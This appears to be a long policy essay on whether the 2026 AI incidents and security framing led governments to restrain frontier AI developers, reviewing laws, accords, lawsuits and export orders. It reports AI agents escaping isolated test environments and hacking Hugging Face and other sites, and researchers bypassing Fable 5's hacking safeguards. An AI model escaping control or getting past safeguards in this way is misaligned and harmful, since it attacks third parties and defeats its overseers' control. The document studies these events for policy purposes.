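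Few of these technologies promised both large profits and military advantage, as AI does. Reactors turned out to be expensive, and banks have no military use. Biological weapons are a closer comparison on the military side. The United States renounced them in 1969 and many countries signed a treaty against them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme. Grace suspects that such weapons may not be very useful, in which case countries gave up little by renouncing them. Her better example is human genetic modification, which might make a country more competitive but which hardly anyone pursues, even without an explicit agreement between countries. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But the benefits of that technology would take a generation to appear, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks.

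Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, drew a different lesson from nuclear weapons in a comment on Sharpe's essay. He supports agreements to reduce arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons alone. A country can cut its arsenal as a gesture of good faith because a small arsenal still deters attack. Like Aschenbrenner, Shulman values a lead in AI for the time it leaves for safety work, so he thinks a country would lose more by giving up that lead than by cutting its arsenal. The example of nuclear arms control may therefore lead people to underestimate what a country would lose by restraining its AI development alone.

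The comparison with nuclear weapons can also make restraint look less likely than it is. An AI that escapes control would harm its owner, unlike a bomb in storage. Barnett, replying to the same essay, argued that developers and investors would die in an AI catastrophe with everyone else, so they cannot shift the danger onto others as a polluting factory does. He thinks they race because they disagree about how large the risk is. If he is right, evidence that changed their minds could restrain them more effectively than fear of nuclear war restrained the superpowers, which kept building weapons in the hope that only the other side would have to fear them.

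## Whether AI incidents have led to binding rules

The AI incidents of 2026 are a fairly direct test of the claim that visible danger produces restraint. By early December, officials had questioned AI companies, sued one of them and drafted some severe proposals. But Congress, the European Union and the three American states with frontier AI laws had not imposed any new binding duties on developers in response. Some binding duties took effect in those months, and others were due to take effect in January 2027, but lawmakers had agreed on them before the public heard of any incident.

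### The incidents

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part. California says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

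Anthropic and Meta also said that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, named Google DeepMind and some independent organisations that evaluate models as well, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The AI agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. One incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

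The July attack comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But nobody is known to have died, and most voters probably noticed no effect on their lives.

### Duties that lawmakers had already agreed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incidents showed that the reporting duty has a gap. It covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A developer whose agents hack another company may therefore not have to report it.

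New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and its final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it puts heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

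Large developers must also send New York summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. OpenAI's agents were in a research environment when they attacked Hugging Face, so a law that covered only released models would not have covered them. New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a voluntary promise to halt at some level of danger becomes enforceable if the company writes it into that framework. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The prospect of a fine also gives the company a reason to promise less.

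The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. A fine that size may be enough to make a company file a report, which costs little, but it would hardly persuade the company to keep a promise to delay a valuable model.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The audit requirement makes it the strongest of the three on the scale. Illinois adopted the law before the incidents became public, so they can't have caused it.

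The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. The Act had set that date long before, so the timing could again mislead. The office can demand documents and corrective steps, run its own evaluations and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Virkkunen says that the Act also requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models, which amounts to a required audit. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

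At the same time, the EU loosened other parts of the Act by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. These rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, so the delay did not weaken the duties on frontier developers. The EU's choice fits Collingridge's dilemma, though a legislature can have other reasons for a delay.

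### Washington's response

Only Congress could pass a law binding every American developer, and Congress stalled in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several bipartisan safety bills were circulating but none had enough support to pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to move first. By September 28, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according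 to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The next day Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That wording describes the summer's incidents so closely that they almost certainly influenced it.

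The accord has no penalties, so it is only a voluntary promise, though some of its commitments would rank higher on the scale if a law required them. It does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, Trump issued an executive order that binds federal agencies, but it told them to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows.

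The accord still has some value. The leaders of six big companies agreed to hire auditors, whereas in 2024 several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits. The leaders also acknowledged in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But each company chooses its own auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

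On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The task force's report will also cover the role of the federal government, Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes, but Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high." His appointment does not slow AI development and may speed it up, as the American response to Sputnik did for space technology.

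### California's response

California did more than Washington, though less than the number of its new laws suggests. The legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on August 31, the last day of its session. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the most relevant, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains both. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems in California for compliance with state law must be registered with the state from January 1, 2029. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for an additional government credential.

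Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. The incentive to hire one is that a company sued over harm from its model can cite the audit in its defence, although the audit will not settle the case. The laws do bind auditors, so if California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have rules on who may do them, which could save a year or more.

The incidents probably helped these two laws a little. When Newsom signed them, he said that recent incidents reinforced what California had long recognised, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. But *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the expert report he commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 had already argued for outside evaluation of AI models in June 2025. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that it put one of the report's main recommendations into law.

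Newsom's executive order of September 18 is better evidence that the incidents changed something. It moved some deadlines for the two laws forward by about a year. In it, Newsom also asked experts whether California should place independent auditors inside frontier companies, make developers report more kinds of incidents, and require a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch.

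Newsom returned to some of the same measures after the danger became visible, which is close to the ideal test of tracking one proposal over time. The comparison is imperfect, though. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown had come earlier the same month. Newsom is also likely to run for president in 2028 and benefits from a contrast with Trump. He ordered only a study of the kill switch, which commits him to much less than signing a law would.

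In their November 16 report, the experts proposed letting state officials order a model's immediate shutdown given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The order would take effect before court review, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The experts also proposed mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more capable AI, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. On the seven-step scale, these proposals range from a required audit to a halt to release, and the cap could slow development directly.

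California's proposed power to halt dangerous AI releases is not yet law. The legislature must first pass a bill, and legislators could not introduce new ones until December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, not Newsom, will probably decide whether to sign it.

A shutdown power would also work only if officials learned of the danger in time. The experts want developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a little more than two days, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, so it could have been over before a report was due. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. In a fast incident, the company's controls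 matter more than the state's, which is a reason to test the company's controls beforehand.

### Old powers and new cases

Governments can restrain a company without a new law if an existing one applies. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and competed unfairly by assuring the public that it ran strictly controlled tests while it ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and to give up any profits it made from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

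The incidents clearly caused this case, and a court order would bind OpenAI. The order could be a strong brake, depending on what the judge required, but no court has ruled on the allegations. A nuisance claim also concerns harm that has already happened, and an order would change other developers' behaviour only if they feared being sued too.

The EU has used its new powers cautiously. In late August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in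 Europe. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

Her explanation also shows how much a disclosure duty depends on the disclosing company. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and she confirmed that they had filed reports. Even so, the Commission had no overall picture and learned of some cases from the press. She said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

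Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing, which would exclude many of the summer's incidents. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a company challenges that reading, judges may have to decide whether the Act covers the kind of accident that has most alarmed European officials.

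### The measures compared

| Measure | Date | Binding on developers? | Step on the scale | Settled before July 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Yes | Disclosure duty | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | In force January 1, 2027 | Yes | Disclosure duty | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Yes | Required audit | Yes |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Yes | Required audit | Yes |
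| EU requests for information | Late August and November 6 | Yes, under the formal requests | Disclosure duty | The power yes, the questions no |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9 | No, only on auditors | Groundwork for a required audit | The idea yes, the laws no |
| California executive order | September 18 | No, only on state agencies | None | No |
| White House accord | September 29 | No | Voluntary promise | No |
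| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | No | None | No |
| California's expert proposals | November 16 | No | Up to a halt to release, if enacted | No |
| California's suit against OpenAI | November 16 | Only if a court orders it | Depends on the order | No |

Every law in the table that binds developers was settled before the attack. The later measures are promises, preparations, or uses of older powers against particular companies. New York followed the same pattern in the autumn. Hochul said in September that she was considering adding kill switches to the RAISE Act, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce AI laws.

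New York, Illinois and the EU all legislated because they feared catastrophic risks that had not yet materialised. This supports the claim that governments can act without a disaster, but not the claim that incidents make them act faster.

### Too weak or too early

OpenAI's announcement and the latest reports from Congress, in the first days of December, are only about four and a half months apart. Whether the lack of new binding rules counts against the incidents' influence depends on how soon such rules could have appeared. Let *q* be the chance, as it looked in July, that the incidents would eventually produce a binding rule. Let *f* be the chance that such a rule, if it was ever going to come, would have come within four and a half months. If none has come by then, the chance that one is still on its way is

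q(1 − f) / (1 − qf).

Suppose *q* was 50%. If only a tenth of such rules arrive that fast, the chance drops to 47%, and we have learned almost nothing from the autumn. If half of them arrive that fast, the chance drops to 33%.

For legislatures, *f* is surely small. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed its final version nine months later, and it takes effect nine months after that. California's session ended only 41 days after OpenAI's announcement, and members of Congress were about to leave to campaign. Dodd-Frank took 22 months, even though it followed a crisis that hurt far more people. It would have been remarkable for any of these bodies to pass a new frontier-AI law by December.

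Presidents, governors and agencies can act much faster, so their response over the same months is more informative. The Trump administration had restricted Anthropic's models by order in June. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, less than three weeks after a scandal broke over Nvidia's ties to a suspected Chinese agent, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. The administration thus had time to impose, or at least propose, a binding safety duty on developers. It chose a voluntary accord instead, and the president openly gave his reasons. The federal executive's response was therefore weak because he wanted it to be, and more time alone would not have changed it.

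The elections on November 3 improved the prospects for legislation, but Trump could still veto a bill. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. WPXI reported that, as of December 4, Congress still had no consensus on what a law should contain. But Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports compulsory audits, thought a federal law was more likely than a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress.

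A strong state law could come sooner. If California's legislature again leaves most of its work to the end of August, a bill for a shutdown power still wouldn't reach the governor until September 2027, fourteen months after the attack. On SB 53's timetable, it would take effect in January 2028. Public alarm would have to last that long, or new incidents would have to renew it.

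## Whether national-security framing restrains AI or shields it

Washington did force Anthropic to withdraw its best models in 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On June 12 the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two of the company's models under export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed a weakened order on AI testing. He had postponed a stricter version because, he said, it could threaten the American lead over China. The official reason for both the restriction and the weakening was concern about foreign rivals.

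### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how politicians turn problems into matters of security, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority, such as a president or a general, claims that a threat will destroy something valuable unless people act at once. The thing in danger is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or the natural environment. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim, which lets the speaker break the usual rules, for example by acting in secret, skipping votes or overriding rights. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred normal politics, because emergency measures escape scrutiny.

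Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so an accurate warning can still be an attempt at securitization. Under the theory, security measures may or may not restrain a technology, depending on what the speaker names as the threat.

| Named threat | What is in danger | Measures that would follow | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| China builds the strongest AI first | American power | Subsidies, fewer rules, a national project | Faster |
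| Spies or criminals misuse American AI | Computer networks, power grids | Security tests, limits on who may use a model | Little change, though release slows |
| AI escapes its developers' control | Human life everywhere | Halts to training, inspections, treaties | Slower |

Politicians can move between these threats in one speech. A model that is good at hacking is useful to the American military, dangerous if Chinese spies obtain it, and harder to contain if it acts on its own.

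The theory is vaguest about the audience. Congress must approve a new law, and its members worry about voters. But an executive order needs only the president's signature, so a few people who can phone him may matter more than public opinion.

### The case that security talk shields AI

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that security talk in America has mostly protected AI companies from rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. His best evidence is what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on an AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google said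 policy decisions would settle a global competition, and it asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

Politicians made the same argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said that America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Technology companies had used this reasoning before ChatGPT was released. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

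Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though the evidence there is thinner because officials deliberate in private. China's 2023 rules for generative AI kept strict controls on content and required security assessments, but dropped a draft requirement that every service get a licence in advance.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, has made a similar case since 2023. It argues that companies present themselves as national assets, which makes any rule against them look like help for China. It says they now cite the race with China when asking for public money, electricity and land, as well as for freedom from rules. If so, national-security framing also speeds up entrenchment, because a government that has paid for data centres has its own reason to keep them in use.

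These documents show that companies and politicians use the China argument, but not that it changes anyone's mind. A company that dislikes regulation would oppose it on other grounds if it couldn't cite China. Measuring the argument's effect would take an experiment in which people, preferably including legislators, read the same proposed rule with and without a mention of China. Some of the companies' requests are also for more government testing, which can be justified on security grounds as easily as fewer rules can. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model at short notice.

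Abiri also argues that sacrificing safety for a lead in AI defeats its own purpose. It makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies a lot, and racing leaves the country safer overall. On the first condition, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that fast, he says, a country gives up safety for an advantage that soon disappears.

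Supporters of racing can use the same figures, since a rival only 2% behind is also a reason not to lose a month. The disagreement is therefore about how much rules slow a company down, which depends on their design. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and must wait 30 days before releasing each one, while its researchers keep working. Its customers would get every model 30 days late, but the delays wouldn't add up. A rule that stopped training for 30 days out of every 90 would cut training time by a third, and the loss would grow with each model.

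Nathan Sears's historical study found that governments facing threats to human survival put their own nation first, which supports Abiri's pessimism about security framing. But a few dramatic failures, such as the Baruch Plan, are weak evidence about smaller agreements such as the 1963 test ban.

### What governments mean by safety

Official documents give another way to check what governments treat as the danger. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. A program moved through each text 15 words at a time and recorded which terms appeared together. Guo and Zhang then built a network for each jurisdiction, linking the terms that kept company more often than chance would explain. They measured the strength of each link with normalised pointwise mutual information:

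NPMI(x, y) = ln[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −ln P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of the 15-word windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The result is 1 if the two terms always appear together and 0 if they appear together only as often as chance predicts. For example, if "safety" appears in 10% of windows, "health" in 5% and both in 2%, the result is about 0.35.

In the European texts, "high risk" was directly linked to about 37% of the other terms. The most influential terms, meaning those linked to other well-connected terms, referred to the formal check a product must pass before sale and the outside bodies that carry it out. "Safety" was closest to "health". The American network centred on "risk", and its influential terms were education, employment and finance. American "safety" was associated with the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability".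 Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the Chinese texts, it was closest to "stability", and the influential terms concerned AI-generated content and how to label it.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things: a product in Europe, a system to improve in America, and part of the social order in China. A government can therefore become much stricter about "AI safety" without restraining frontier training. China, for example, could tighten its labelling rules every year without slowing any laboratory's work.

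The study is less informative about securitization itself. Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have made AI a security issue. But concern about jobs, schools and banks looks like a matter for ordinary regulation, and word counts can't show whether a government claimed exceptional powers. The American texts also include Biden's executive order, so the network partly describes a policy that Trump had already revoked.

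Their central idea, that governments respond to new threats through the institutions they already have, does fit what happened next. In June 2026 the United States had no law for recalling an AI model, so officials used a law they had previously applied to chips.

### How Executive Order 14409 became weaker

The order Trump signed on June 2 began as a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that officials feared for government networks and the economy. Under a May draft, companies would have voluntarily shown new models to the government before release. Lawfare reported that the White House invited company leaders to a May 21 signing ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump explained that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

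Trump's explanation is good evidence for Abiri, but it may be incomplete. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken to him between the previous evening and that morning. If the source is right, China was a respectable justification for a decision Trump would have made anyway. In securitization theory's terms, Trump was both the speaker and the audience, and the three men had a last chance to persuade him.

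The version Trump signed twelve days later was narrower. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks got the testing period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, also pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives security agencies the main role. They must develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,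 and may choose those partners together with officials.

A company that follows the whole procedure accepts an outside test and a limit on access, but one that refuses breaks no rule, so the scheme counts as a voluntary promise on the seven-step scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the scheme would leave gaps if important developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. The tests also cover only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but willing to deceive its developers.

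Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It told the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models widely, and said those systems should be reliable and controllable. The government was preparing to depend more on AI models while also preparing to check them for danger.

The licensing clause mattered less than its supporters may have hoped. It says only that nothing "in this section" authorises the creation of a licensing requirement, though a White House official later said that the order bars mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another section leaves every department's legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department already had the power to require export licences, and it used that power ten days later.

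### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

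Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. In practice, the limit on access led to the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

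The government and Anthropic disagreed about almost everything else. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the bypass could make the model work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow bypass that revealed minor, already known flaws. It later tested the claim by giving other models the same tasks. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models that attempted the exploit demonstration succeeded. These are Anthropic's own results, though others could repeat the comparison fairly easily.

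Anthropic also objected to the standard. It doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. A government that withdrew every model with a narrow weakness would therefore stop almost all frontier model releases. Officials had justified the rule by fear of hackers, but if they applied it consistently, it would be one of the strongest brakes on AI anyone has proposed.

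### A law written for exports

The legal basis was weak in places, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The rule it cited concerns military intelligence work in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered nearly every foreigner and did not say what military use the models made possible.

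Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. The existing rules weaken that argument, because they let American companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the original code. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

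On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. Commerce let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30, ending the government's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. In return for the lifting of the controls, it promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

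Anthropic changed the models slightly. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. This kind of fix helps explain why the restriction was short. Officials had named a particular weakness, so they could declare the problem solved when Anthropic repaired it. A filter on users' requests would not have been enough if they had named loss of control as the threat.

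Competition may also have hastened the order's end. The Next Web says that several outlets linked the reversal to industry complaints and to worry that foreign rivals would gain while a leading American model went unused. The government has not confirmed this interpretation. Officials originally feared that a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach Mythos, according to a report based on anonymous sources. If both accounts are true, fear of China helps explain both why Washington imposed the order and why it dropped it 18 days later.

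### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, officials restricted another model without issuing an order. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time Washington had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

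OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to begin with only about 20 partners or to need approval for each customer. It complied with a limited release on June 26, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Government experts tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got GPT-5.6 13 days later, on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

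Accounts differ on how voluntary this was. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies. A White House official said that companies alone decide when to release a model and that no permission "is required or granted". Both accounts could be literally true, because Lutnick had no licence to grant but had just shown that he could act against a company that released a model he thought dangerous.

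In July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

A short calculation shows when such a threat works. Suppose cooperating delays a release by W days. If the company refuses, there is a chance π that the government forces it to withdraw the model for D days, and each day of withdrawal costs k times as much as a day of waiting, because customers have already built the model into their work. The company loses less by cooperating if

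W < πkD.

GPT-5.6's release was delayed by 13 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18. If a day of withdrawal harms OpenAI as much as a day of waiting, it should cooperate by delaying a release only if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal order is above 72%. If a day of withdrawal is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 24%.

The model's value cancels out of the inequality because it multiplies both sides. A company with a model worth ten times as much loses ten times as much by waiting, but also ten times as much if the government withdraws it. On this reasoning, companies would not defy the government just because AI had become more valuable. They would defy it if they stopped believing it would carry out its threat, perhaps because the armed forces had come to rely on their models or because officials thought China was too close. Whether companies resist near AGI may therefore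 depend more on the government's needs than on their profits.

### When officials treat a company's limits as the threat

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is another reason to doubt that security agencies will restrain AI. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

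Anthropic's conditions concerned how the military could use AI, so they were not a brake on its development. But the designation reversed the usual security argument, because officials treated a developer's refusal as the danger and used a security power to punish it. A company that later declined to build a more capable model for the armed forces might face similar treatment.

The dispute also made the June order look vindictive to some observers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and according to early reports, the government had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models. The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later weakens that suspicion. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which implies a policy based on what a model can do. But OpenAI got a request before launch, while Anthropic got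 an order after launch, and nobody outside the government can tell how much of that difference came from timing and how much from the earlier dispute.

### Security powers compared with civilian rules

The June measures came much faster than any new AI law could have. They also gave the companies fewer reasons and less chance to object than ordinary regulation does.

| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request on GPT-5.6 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
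|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Less than 90 minutes to comply | In place at launch | In force about 18 months after the legislature passed it | Officials normally begin by asking for information |
| Reasons | The letter gave no specific concern | An unnamed source cited the model's capability | The law sets out the duties | The Act sets out the duties |
| Appeal | A lawsuit on unsettled law | No formal decision to challenge | The company can defend itself in court | EU courts can review decisions |
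| Duration | 18 days | 13 days | Until lawmakers change it | Until lawmakers change it |
| Reach | Access, including by foreign employees | Public release | Disclosure, including of risks from internal use | Tests, corrective steps and fines; coverage of models in testing is disputed |

Commerce could act quickly partly because few people had to agree. Kessler told Congress that the letter needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the law under which courts review federal agencies. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before it paid for more enforcement.

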